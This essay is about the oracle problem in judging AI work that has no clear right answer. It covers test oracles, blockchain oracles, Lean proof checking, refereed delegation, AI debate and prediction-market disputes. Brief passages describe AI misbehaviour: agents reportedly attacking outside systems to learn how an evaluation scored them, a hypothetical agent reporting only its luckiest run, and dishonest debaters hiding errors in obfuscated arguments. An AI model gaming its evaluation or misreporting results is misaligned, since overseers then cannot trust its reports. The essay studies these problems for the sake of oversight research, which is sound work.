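# The oracle problem in judging AI work that has no clear right answer

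## The oracle problem and the AI work that raises it

The oracle problem arises when a system has to act on an answer it cannot check. For example, a contract may have to pay one of two bettors, or a company may have to decide whether to trust a report from an AI agent. An oracle is the person, procedure or program whose answer the system accepts in such cases.

AI has made the problem more pressing. AI agents write code and prove theorems, and software can check much of that output. They also write safety assessments and research conclusions, for which no test or proof exists. Somebody has to judge those, and may be careless, biased or not know enough to do it well. The problem's name comes from software testers and, decades later, blockchain developers, who faced versions of it.

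### Two origins of the term

Testing a program means running it on an input and deciding whether the output is right. This can be easy when the tester already knows the right output. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, gives the example of a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 15 and 20 it should return 5, and any other output means the function is wrong. But a large simulation is built to compute something nobody knows yet, so the tester may have no correct answer to compare its output against.

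Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term "test oracle" to William Howden's 1978 work and define it as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* dealt with programs that have no oracle, or whose right output someone could work out in theory but not in practice. Research on the problem lagged behind nearly four decades of work on automating the choice of test inputs, and Barr and colleagues point out that none of those advances helps to decide whether the outputs are right. Where no automatic method is adequate, a human must judge the outputs as a last resort, and may know expectations and norms that nobody wrote down.

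Their survey also states the problem formally. Let G be the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and let D be the real oracle. For a piece of behaviour *a*, D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), meaning that everything it accepts is correct. It is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), meaning that it accepts everything correct. Real oracles are generally not both sound and complete. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* names the two resulting errors. A miss, where the tester believes a faulty program has passed, violates soundness. A false alarm, where the tester believes a good program has failed, violates completeness.

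*A Green Checkmark Is an Agreed-Upon Guess* (2026), an essay by a protocol tester, describes the weaknesses of several oracles that software testers use. An expected answer written by hand is only as good as the writer's understanding at the time. Comparing the program with a second one that does the same job exposes every bug except those the two share. A general property, such as the rule that reversing a list twice gives back the original list, catches errors nobody predicted, but only if someone thought of the property. Human reviewers are flexible but expensive, and they tend to make the same mistakes as each other. A passing test therefore shows only that the program and the oracle agree, not that the program is right.

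The oracle problem has a different cause in blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers keep in common. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and moves money when certain conditions hold. Every computer on the network must be able to rerun the program and get the same result. Kota (2026) explains in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* that a call to an outside website would break this, because two computers asking at different moments could get different replies. So a smart contract cannot look up who won an election, and some trusted process has to supply the fact. Attackers have targeted that process. According to figures Kota cites, 41 attacks that manipulated oracles cost decentralised finance (lending and trading services built from smart contracts) more than $400 million in 2022 alone.

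In both versions, a verdict from outside takes effect as if it were true. If the oracle is wrong, no later step corrects the error, so the test suite still passes or the money is still transferred.

The oracle problems in software testing and smart contracts differ in what makes the oracle unreliable. In software testing, the right answer may be unknown, but usually nobody is trying to corrupt the verdict. A smart contract typically needs a fact that is publicly known, but someone could profit by supplying a false one. Judging an AI agent's work can involve both problems, since the right answer may be unknown and the agent, or whoever runs it, gets paid if the judge approves the work.

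### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

AI tasks raise the oracle problem to different degrees. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy that comes from Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, have clear success criteria on which experts reliably agree. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack clear success criteria, and competent experts may disagree about the result.

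A fuzzy task can be easy. Bowkis and colleagues count recognising objects in pictures as fuzzy, because it is hard to specify what makes an image an image of a bus. But almost anyone can tell whether a picture shows a bus, so ordinary people are a good oracle for tasks like this.

The serious trouble is with what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically wrong, not merely divided. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light waves. Physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. If asked in 1880 whether the aether existed, a panel of leading physicists would probably have given a confident, nearly unanimous wrong answer.

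This kind of task is different because asking a judge repeatedly can make a wrong verdict more likely. Barr and colleagues extend their definitions to oracles that give a verdict only with some probability, and require such an oracle to beat a coin flip by a real margin. With that margin, repeated asking can give any desired level of confidence. If a judge is right 60% of the time on a given case, and its errors are independent from one asking to the next, a majority over 101 askings is right about 98% of the time, but if the judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. Adding judges, or asking one judge repeatedly, removes noise, but it makes an error look like a consensus when the judges lean the wrong way together.

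In a July 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) described the difficulty as a missing label for a yes-or-no question, whose true answer exists but is not available to the person who needs it. His examples were which of two assistant responses is better, whether a statement is true, and whether a human came to harm during a long series of actions by an AI agent. He said developers could still pay people to answer most such questions, but he expected that to stop working. In *Alignment is not solved*, written in January 2026, Leike (2026) reported that his team had not made much progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for a good part of 2025. The team did not really know why. Its best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which it had labels do not benefit from reasoning, which left its methods little to improve.

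Scoring an oracle requires a ground truth, which these tasks lack, so researchers use substitutes to measure progress. Bowkis and colleagues suggest questions that a specialist can judge and a layperson cannot, so that the specialist's answer can be used to score the layperson's. They also suggest finished research projects whose results came out after a model's training data ends. In his talk, Leike adds deliberate tampering, which involves inserting a flaw into a piece of work of unknown quality and checking whether the judge prefers the original. He warns that the choice of flaws matters a lot and that natural ones are hard to make. All of these substitutes are chosen or built to have a known answer, so a judge who does well on them may still do badly where no answer is known.

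### A medical chatbot as the running example

Suppose a company has built a chatbot that answers patients' questions about symptoms and medicines. The chatbot's job is already fuzzy. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, an earlier essay that used the word "fuzzy", gave health advice as an example of a task for which no simple automatic training signal is adequate. Before release, the company has an AI agent test the chatbot and report whether it is safe. The agent writes 2,000 patient questions, puts them to the chatbot, grades the replies, computes how often the advice was dangerous, cites some medical literature and concludes that the chatbot is safe. The company then has to decide whether to accept the report.

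Part of that decision has clear right answers. Someone can check whether the agent's code runs, whether the numbers match when recomputed from the saved conversations, and whether the cited papers exist. A program could do nearly all of this with little compute.

Whether the tests covered the right dangers and whether the conclusion follows from the results are both fuzzy questions. For example, all 2,000 test questions might be written in fluent, complete sentences with the symptoms correctly named. Frightened people do not write like that, and a chatbot that handles those questions well might miss a heart attack that a patient describes as bad indigestion. The report would still pass every crisp check. If the human reviewers also write fluent sentences and find the test questions natural, they may repeatedly miss the gap too, and the company then has a hard-to-supervise task.

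The crisp and fuzzy parts are also harder to separate than they look. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which an AI agent attacks a model to find its failures. This work requires judgment even though it appears crisp, because somebody has to choose which behaviours to look for, build the test environment, interpret what the model did and decide how to present it. The agent testing the chatbot made such choices when it decided what would count as dangerous advice, before there was any error rate to reproduce.

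Leike is not very worried about such choices. In *Alignment is not solved*, he estimates that decisions resting on taste take up only a very small fraction of his field's research time. He says that progress in many areas of that research is measurable, and expects that in others researchers could write a scoring guide and refine it until it was hard to game. His estimate may be right, but the time a decision takes is a poor guide to its consequences. Choosing which patients to imitate might take the agent a few seconds and determine whether the whole report is worth anything. Bowkis and colleagues go further and argue that reviewers of automated safety research will not see errors of this kind.

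### Three ways an answer can be missing

The agent wrote in its report, "The chatbot gave no dangerous advice in 2,000 conversations, so it is safe to release." A sceptical reader could raise three objections, each of which calls for a different oracle: that the agent never ran 2,000 conversations, that "dangerous" could mean several things, or that 2,000 conversations of this sort are not enough to support the conclusion.

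Whether the conversations took place is a matter of fact, but the company cannot observe it. The company needs a way to learn the fact without letting anyone alter it. Logs and reruns can provide this, as can several reporters with no stake in the result. Deposits that a liar would forfeit, or votes among people able to look up the answer, can also work, because the answer can be checked and a false report risks exposure. Much of this runs automatically for structured facts. Chainlink, a network that combines reports from many computers, supplies smart contracts with asset prices and sports scores, though Kota considers it less well suited to subjective or ambiguous outcomes.

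Some hidden facts are out of reach because checking them would be unsafe, a problem Griffin (2026) raises in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*. The most informative test of a drug is to give it to patients, but patients may die if it fails. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the results may not match what happens in a body. Likewise, the company could learn how dangerous its chatbot is by releasing it to everyone and counting the injuries, but it shouldn't. It has to rely on a substitute such as the 2,000 conversations, and somebody must then judge how well they represent real use, which turns a question of hidden fact into one of judgement.

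The quarrel over "dangerous" is a case of ambiguity. Both sides can have the full transcripts and still disagree, because one counts a missing warning as dangerous and the other counts only harmful instructions. More evidence or more honest reporters will not help. Huyen describes a real example in three open-source evaluation tools, MLflow, Ragas and LlamaIndex. All three offer a measure called "faithfulness", meaning how well an answer sticks to the material the model received, but each gives the judge different instructions. One scores from 1 to 5, another gives 0 or 1, and the third gives a yes or no, and the results are not comparable. Writing resolution criteria beforehand can work, along with giving someone the authority to interpret them in cases they don't cover. These criteria are rules that fix what counts as each outcome and which sources to use in deciding it. A vote can also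 pick one reading, but it doesn't establish which reading is true.

The remaining question is whether the results justify the conclusion "safe to release". Even if everyone accepts the transcripts and the definition of danger, competent people may still disagree on whether the evidence is enough, and no record settles it. The candidate methods for judging this are expert panels, AI judges, payment rules that reward honest opinions, and scalable oversight, a family of methods meant to let weaker judges supervise systems more capable than themselves. Deposits help much less on their own, because someone who stakes money on the claim that the chatbot is safe is in effect betting on what the final judge will say. The bet is only as informative as that judge is competent. If the task is hard to supervise, even a careful panel that is competent by ordinary standards may be wrong.

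### Prediction markets

Most of the evidence on oracles in actual use comes from prediction markets, where people trade contracts whose payoff depends on a future event. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. At a price of 70 cents, a trader who thinks the event 80% likely expects to make 10 cents by buying, so prices move towards the traders' combined estimate of the probability. Afterwards, the oracle must declare whether the event happened so that the market can pay out, even if the facts are in dispute. Traders are therefore betting on the oracle's ruling, and the price reflects the probability of the event itself only when the oracle is reliable. Suppose the event is 90% likely and the oracle misreports one outcome in ten, whichever way it went. The chance of a "yes" ruling is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so a sensible trader will pay no more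 than 82 cents.

Polymarket is a prediction market that runs on a blockchain and, by Kota's figures, handled over $33 billion in trades in 2025. It settles its questions through UMA, a blockchain protocol whose optimistic oracle accepts a claim backed by a deposit unless someone challenges it in time. Kalshi is a federally regulated American exchange. Its staff settle its markets against sources that it names in advance, and a committee handles ambiguous cases.

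These markets have real money at stake and a long record of rulings, which laboratory studies of judging usually lack, but their questions are a lopsided sample. Of the 1,189 settled Kalshi questions that Kota used to test AI judges, 810 concerned politics, sports or entertainment, ten concerned science and technology, and two concerned health. A question about who won a match has a date by which the answer will be known and a public source that will report it, so when it goes wrong the cause is usually a hidden fact or loose wording. The question of whether a medical chatbot is safe to release has neither a date nor a source of that kind. The ground truth in Kota's data also consists of Kalshi's own rulings, so a judge's score measures how well it agrees with Kalshi.

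## What a machine can check, and disputes narrowed to one checkable step

Kalshi's staff have to read a source and decide what it means for the question, but for some questions a program can compute the verdict. Such machine checks cost little to run, can't be bribed, and normally give the same verdict every time, so developers use them to train and test models. A verifiable reward is a training signal from an automatic check. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program marks each one, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. However, each check settles a narrower question than the one its users care about.

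### Exact answers and unit tests

The weakest check compares a final answer with a stored one. A program can mark a million attempts this way quickly, but a correct answer may come from a guess or bad reasoning. Someone also has to solve the problem first to supply the stored answer. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* that people can no longer reliably write and verify questions hard enough to compare the best models.

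A unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. In *Research Update* (2025), a study by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, one task was to write a function that cuts text by visible characters, so that a family emoji made of several hidden codes counts as one character. The human developers had written 26 tests for it, covering ten kinds of input. Code that passes these tests works on the tested inputs, but it may fail on others or be too tangled for other programmers to maintain.

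METR studied how often AI-written code that passes its tests is usable. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken human developers 1.3 hours each on average. It passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found none that a project could accept as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed all the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the core function wrong. The reviewers estimated that a passing submission needed another 26 minutes of human work, about a third of the time the original developers took for a whole task. The sample is very small, the projects have unusually high standards, and the reviewers did not work on those projects.

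In a larger study by METR (2026), four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches meant to fix real software faults. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores patches by running tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval scores 50%. On that scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, and METR concluded that roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some did not fix the fault.

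The experts accepted only 68% of the work that their own projects had once taken. They had to review it without their usual automated tools, which may explain some of the rejections. Expert review is therefore a noisy oracle too, but the gap remains after METR adjusts for the noise. METR does not treat the gap as a fixed limit on ability, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, and better instructions might fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the gap may well be a different size now.

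Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write the tests in a code submission to validate one specific change, so the tests can reject other valid solutions. METR checked 27 of the benchmark's issues for this problem and found it in one. Misses (tests passing faulty code) were far more common there than false alarms (tests rejecting valid code).

An automatic score also gives an agent a target other than the task. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents had attacked outside systems largely to learn how an evaluation was scoring them.

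### Re-running the work

Re-execution means running the same code on the same data and comparing the output with the reported result. It catches invented and miscopied numbers, which is important when an AI agent writes the report.

A rerun needs a full record of the original run. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate research and found that code had been released for 83% of them. The execution traces or random seeds that a reviewer needs to reproduce a run had been released for only 38%. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, and without it even a faithful rerun can give a different answer.

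Even a perfect rerun doesn't show that the experiment was any good. An agent that ran an experiment fifty times and reported only the luckiest run would pass the check, because anyone with the seed can repeat that run. A rerun of the chatbot tests would also reproduce the unrealistically fluent questions.

### Formal proofs

A formal proof covers every case, which no set of tests can do. Mathematicians can write proofs as code in the programming language Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against the rules of logic. In *We have proof automation now*, the programmer Langley (2026) explains that, in theory, once the statement is correct, it matters only that a proof exists, so nobody has to read it. The time needed to write proofs used to put most people off. The team that verified seL4, the core of an operating system, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on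 designing and writing the code. AI models now do much of the proof work.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026, covering 372 problems, shows the value of machine checking. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. According to Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about doing mathematics in Lean, about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not. Lean's kernel catches this kind of error, which a tired reader can miss.

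But a kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. The Xena Project gives an example using Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The Lean version looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. That mistake is harmless because the statement is false and no proof of it will pass. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove than intended is worse, because the proof passes and everyone believes the harder theorem has been proved.

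The more common problem in OpenAI's release was code that proved less than the paper did. Of 290 results with Lean code, the Xena Project found about 38 whose code did not even state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, the Xena Project reported that nobody had checked this systematically, though it saw no reason to expect failures.

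Comparing the two statements is usually easy for an expert, but it gets hard when the statement depends on many definitions. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. Understanding the Lean statement requires reading around 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully, and argues that the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

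The kernel can have bugs as well, and AI agents have become good at finding them. In response, Lean now comes with four additional checkers, one of which has a formal proof of its own consistency, as Lean's creator describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recounts how mathematicians turned to that checker, which he had just built, when an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026. He had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

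The weak point is the match between what a file proves and what people say it proves. *The Footprint Moved*, from the anonymous website Artificial Wasteland, audited the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. Mathematical statements are precise enough to compare in this way, but nobody knows how to write a requirement like "gives no dangerous medical advice" in Lean.

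### Halving a dispute about a computation

A full rerun takes as much computation as the original. That is a problem if the referee is slow or expensive to use, as a blockchain is, or if the original run took thousands of chips several weeks. In 2011, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum worked out a method that requires less computation, called refereed delegation. The referee steps in only when two parties report different results, and even then reruns almost none of the computation.

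Suppose Ann and Ben both run a program of a million steps on the same input. Ann gets 812 and Ben gets 640. Each has kept a record of the computer's memory after every step and can send a referee a short fingerprint of any entry. They agree on step 0, the input, and disagree on step 1,000,000. The referee asks both for the fingerprint at step 500,000.

If the two fingerprints match, the records diverge somewhere in the second half; otherwise they diverge somewhere in the first. The referee keeps the half that begins with agreement and ends with disagreement, then asks about its midpoint. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so a million steps need 20 rounds (2¹⁹ is 524,288 and 2²⁰ is 1,048,576) and a billion need 30.

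The halving ends at a single step, where both parties accept the state before it but dispute the state after it. The referee runs that one step and sees who was wrong. Inventing false records along the way doesn't help a liar, because any record that starts from the true input and ends in a false result must contain at least one step that doesn't follow from the step before, and the halving leads to one.

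Several blockchain systems have built on this. Truebit, which Teutsch and Reitwießner proposed in 2017, uses it to settle disputes over computations too large for a blockchain to run, and adds payments to keep people checking. Arbitrum runs smart contracts outside the main Ethereum blockchain and narrows disputes over their results in a similar way. Verde, published in 2025 by the company Gensyn, applies it to machine learning. It finds the training step where two runs diverge, then the single operation within that step, such as one matrix multiplication. The referee repeats that operation. Different chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, so two honest parties could end up in a dispute. Gensyn therefore wrote versions of the common operations that fix the order.

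The method works if at least one party is honest and objects in time. If both report the same false result, the referee never checks it. Ann and Ben must also agree on the program and the input beforehand, because the referee decides only whether the output follows from them. For the chatbot, the method would settle a dispute over the computed error rate but not one over the definition of "dangerous" used in the program.

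### Debate between AI systems

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed something similar for arguments in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question and take turns attacking each other's case, and a human judge picks the winner. The judge does not need to follow the whole case. Suppose one debater claims that the chatbot's tests covered every common emergency, and the other replies that the tests left out heart attacks that feel like indigestion. The first debater must either find a question about such a heart attack among the 2,000 or concede the point, and the judge can settle the dispute by reading that question.

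Debate can save the judge a lot of reading. Suppose a case rests on ten claims, each of those on ten more, and so on for six levels. A judge who checked everything at the bottom level would read a million claims. In a debate, the two sides choose one claim to dispute at each level, so the judge reads only six.

Irving and his co-authors put this in terms of complexity theory. A judge who can do only a feasible amount of computation, helped by one adviser who supplies a proof, can settle questions in NP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a feasible amount of memory and unlimited time. Researchers think PSPACE is far larger than NP.

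An honest debater, though, might need more computing than is feasible to find the right reply. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this in 2024 with doubly efficient debate. For a broad class of problems, their protocols let an honest debater win with a feasible amount of computing, even against an opponent that can do far more.

Barnes and Christiano described a worse problem in 2020, the obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater offers a long argument that contains a mistake, and neither side knows where it is. If the argument has 100 equally plausible steps and one is wrong, the honest debater may be certain that the conclusion is false and still have only a 1% chance of pointing to the bad step. If the honest debater points to a sound step instead, the judge finds nothing wrong with it and rules for the dishonest debater. Ann and Ben don't have this problem because the honest one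 has a correct record to check each step against, while a debater who knows only that the conclusion is false has no such record.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each smaller claim and does not have to find the mistake. If it gives each of 100 independent steps a 99% chance of being right, the whole argument has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of being right, which is too low to justify believing the conclusion. To dispute an estimate, the prover has to pick that step and argue about it, so the prover is responsible for finding the decisive step. The method's guarantee holds only for stable arguments, whose conclusions survive small changes in these probabilities. It may not cover a true conclusion that needs all 100 steps to be exactly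 right.

Experiments have mostly used questions with known answers. Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), had language models debate questions about a story that the judge could not see. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. Weaker language models acting as judges scored 76% and 48%. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program confirmed that the quotations were real, so the judge always had some verified text to rely on. A judge would have much less verifiable evidence in a dispute about whether a chatbot is safe enough.

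Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) report in *FindTheFlaws* that early results on debate are favourable. Judges do better with a debate than with a single adviser randomly assigned to the right or wrong side, and more capable debaters lead judges to more accurate verdicts. Recchia and colleagues warn that this may stop on harder questions, where debaters may struggle to explain how they reached an answer. They also object that most studies score only the verdict. A judge may reject a flawed solution for a mistaken reason, and is unlikely to keep getting the verdict right that way on harder cases. They therefore assembled solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, most with an expert's account of the errors in each flawed one. Researchers can use these accounts to score a judge's explanation as well as its verdict. One set contains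 only arguments that correctly classify a program as right or wrong but fail to identify its actual errors.

### Answers that survive their critics

Marro and colleagues replace the answer key with critics. In their method, critique-resilient benchmarking, an answer counts as correct if no critic can show a specific error that a judge confirms within a fixed limit on effort. The error might be a counterexample or a line of algebra that doesn't follow. Critics can also object that the question is badly posed, or that the answer skips so much that nobody could check it in reasonable time. If the judge upholds this last objection, it counts against the answer, so a model gains little by hiding a mistake in an unreadable proof.

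The experiment used eight language models, from the old GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus. Each model wrote and answered one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352 questions. A question was kept only if its author's answer withstood challenges from all the other models. Each of the other seven models then answered the question, and the author either accepted the answer or challenged it. The two could argue for up to five turns each. The models not involved voted on the objection, and if they were not unanimous, people with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science judged it. The human judging took about 90 hours.

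The scores come from a formula much like the one behind chess ratings. The chance that a model's answer survives is 1/(1 + e^−(β−θ)), where β is the model's strength and θ is the question's difficulty. The chance is 50% when β equals θ and 88% when β is two units higher. Fitting the formula to wins and losses gives estimates of both numbers, so nobody has to rate a question's difficulty in advance. The models' resulting ranking correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with their results on three mathematics competitions that have answer keys.

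When Marro and colleagues replaced the human adjudicators with each model in turn, the rankings barely changed, with correlations between 0.98 and 1. Even GPT-3.5, which was by far the worst at answering the questions, judged narrow objections well enough. This is encouraging for scalable oversight, but the human adjudicators could use language models as aids, so their verdicts were not wholly independent of the models'.

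Some wrong answers survive. Among pairs of surviving answers to the same question, 4.2% contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate was 14–18% for pairs that included GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% between frontier models. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that the method misses fewer errors as models improve. It could also mean that frontier models make the same mistakes, so their answers agree and nobody objects. The contradiction rate can't show which explanation is right. Marro and colleagues also note that a confirmed error proves an answer wrong, but survival only means that the critics who examined the answer didn't establish an error.

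### When no single step decides the dispute

All of these methods require the dispute to be narrowed to a small question that a judge can answer correctly. Marro and colleagues call a field "witness-admitting" if wrong answers contain errors that a judge can confirm from a short excerpt. They put mathematics and much of programming in this category, and say it is an open question whether their method would work for ethical reasoning or policy analysis.

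Narrowing a dispute to one checkable step might not settle it, as the dispute over the chatbot shows. Suppose a critic finds that the chatbot answered the message "bad heartburn since lunch, arm feels weird" with advice about antacids. Almost any judge could confirm that this refutes the claim that the chatbot never gives dangerous advice. But the company claims only that the chatbot is safe enough to release. It can accept that the reply was bad and answer that such messages are rare, that doctors on the telephone make the same mistake, and that many patients would otherwise have asked nobody. The critic may accept all this and still think the release reckless.

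The debaters can't halve the dispute any further at that stage, because no single fact would change the verdict. They can break "safe enough" into smaller questions, such as whether the tests covered the right dangers and how many missed emergencies the benefits would justify, but those questions are fuzzy too. A debate can still help by bringing out facts that the judge would have overlooked, including the missing heart attacks. But the judge has to weigh those facts, and if judges reliably get one of the smaller questions wrong, a skilled debater has good reason to steer the argument there.

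## Writing the question: criteria, rubrics and later clarifications

The dispute over whether the chatbot is "safe enough" arises partly because nobody defined the phrase before testing began. Prediction markets have the same problem with much simpler questions. Someone writes the question weeks or months before the event, traders bet on it, and some of the biggest disputes are about the wording.

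### What resolution criteria contain

On Polymarket, a question's written rules, not its title, determine the payout. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed the history of 185,550 Polymarket questions through November 2025 and described what the rules contain.

Resolution criteria define the event that has to happen for "yes" to win, and they set a deadline. Nechepurenko distinguishes the time when the event happens, the time when someone publishes enough evidence of it, and the time from which the rules allow an answer. A rule with only one date may leave unclear which of these has to come before it.

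The rules also specify a source, such as an official website or a consensus of credible news reports, and cover edge cases such as an abandoned match. If neither answer fits, Polymarket can pay half to each side. Drafters still miss many edge cases. After the Super Bowl in February 2026, traders argued over whether Cardi B's dancing on stage counted as a "performance". According to Bloomberg Government's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026), Polymarket decided it did, while Kalshi in effect gave refunds.

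Someone needs the authority to clarify the rules. Anyone can attach a note to a Polymarket question's public record, but according to a comment in the code, users should consider the creator's notes. Polymarket's documentation says a clarification should not change the question's fundamental intent, so someone still has to decide what that intent was.

### A suit, a sale and a peace deal

In 2025 Polymarket asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit in public between 22 May and 30 June. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Wen, Zhou and Huang report in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) that some traders called this a suit, while others objected that it had no tie or that the pieces didn't match. The first answer, on 1 July, was "yes". After nine days and several disputes it became "no", according to The Defiant's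 *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*.

Traders exchanged $242 million on the question, more than 57% of it in the last six days, after the market should have settled. By then everyone could see the photographs, so these traders were betting on how the oracle would interpret the word "suit". A menswear expert told *Wired* magazine that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit, but that most people would not think of it as one. The question's author had not chosen between these two reasonable readings, and adding a sentence about matching cloth would probably have prevented the dispute.

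The next dispute was about the timing of the evidence, not the meaning of "sells". The question was whether Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (The Defiant, 2026) reports that the company sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May and disclosed the sale in a regulatory filing on 1 June, a day after the deadline. Polymarket told the voters deciding the dispute that confirmation after the deadline did not qualify, and the final answer was "no". Versions of the same question with deadlines of 30 June and 31 December paid "yes" without a dispute.

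A question can accept proof at any time or only until the deadline, and either rule is defensible. Under the first, nobody can ever safely declare "no", because a filing next year might reveal a sale. Under the second, the market will sometimes resolve to "no" even though everyone knows the event happened. The usual compromise is a fixed period for disclosure after the event window closes, but someone has to think of it in advance. A company that promised no injuries in its chatbot's first month would face the same problem if a hospital reported a week-four injury in week six.

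The drafters of the Iran question had defined its crucial word, "permanent". Traders were betting on whether the United States and Iran would reach a "permanent peace deal" by 15 June 2026. According to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026), the agreement had to state explicitly that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, or otherwise clearly signal a lasting end to them. CTech's *Was the Iran deal real?* adds that the rules excluded explicitly temporary agreements and required an official signing or unequivocal public confirmation by both governments.

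The two countries then produced a memorandum that supported both sides' arguments. It declared an immediate and permanent end to military operations but also committed them to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days. Its date is uncertain. CTech reports that they signed it on 14 June, The Block reports that they announced it on 15 June, and the traders who lost argue that the formal signing took place only on 17 June. That day President Trump said that if he didn't like the memorandum, the United States would go back to dropping bombs.

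Voters chose "yes", settling a market with $177 million in trading. Critics noted that the two sides were still attacking each other weeks later. Those attacks don't prove the ruling wrong, because under the rules, the answer depended on what the agreement stated, and the peace did not have to last. The definition of "permanent" relied on the words "permanently" and "lasting", so voters still had to decide what those words meant when a document promised permanence and also called for further talks.

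### One thermometer in Paris

A drafter could try to avoid these problems by naming a measuring instrument and accepting whatever it records, but someone may tamper with the instrument. Polymarket's questions about the highest temperature in Paris relied on a sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport. On 15 April 2026 a trader bet $119 that the temperature would pass about 18°C, the sensor recorded a sudden spike, and the trader made $21,398. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) cites the analytics firm Bubblemaps as saying that no other weather station in the area recorded the spike. The sensor had shown a similar jump on 6 April. The French weather service told DL News that it had filed a complaint about tampering, based on physical findings on one of its instruments.

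The wording here was about as precise as it could be, but the question had changed from how warm Paris was to what one sensor recorded. A person with a hairdryer could have changed the sensor's reading without affecting the city's temperature. Polymarket then switched to a sensor at another airport, Le Bourget, but tampering with one sensor could still be enough to change the result. If the rules had used the median of three stations, a cheat would have had to tamper with two of them. An AI agent's report can have the same weakness if everything in it relies on one log file that the agent can edit.

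### Clarifications after trading has begun

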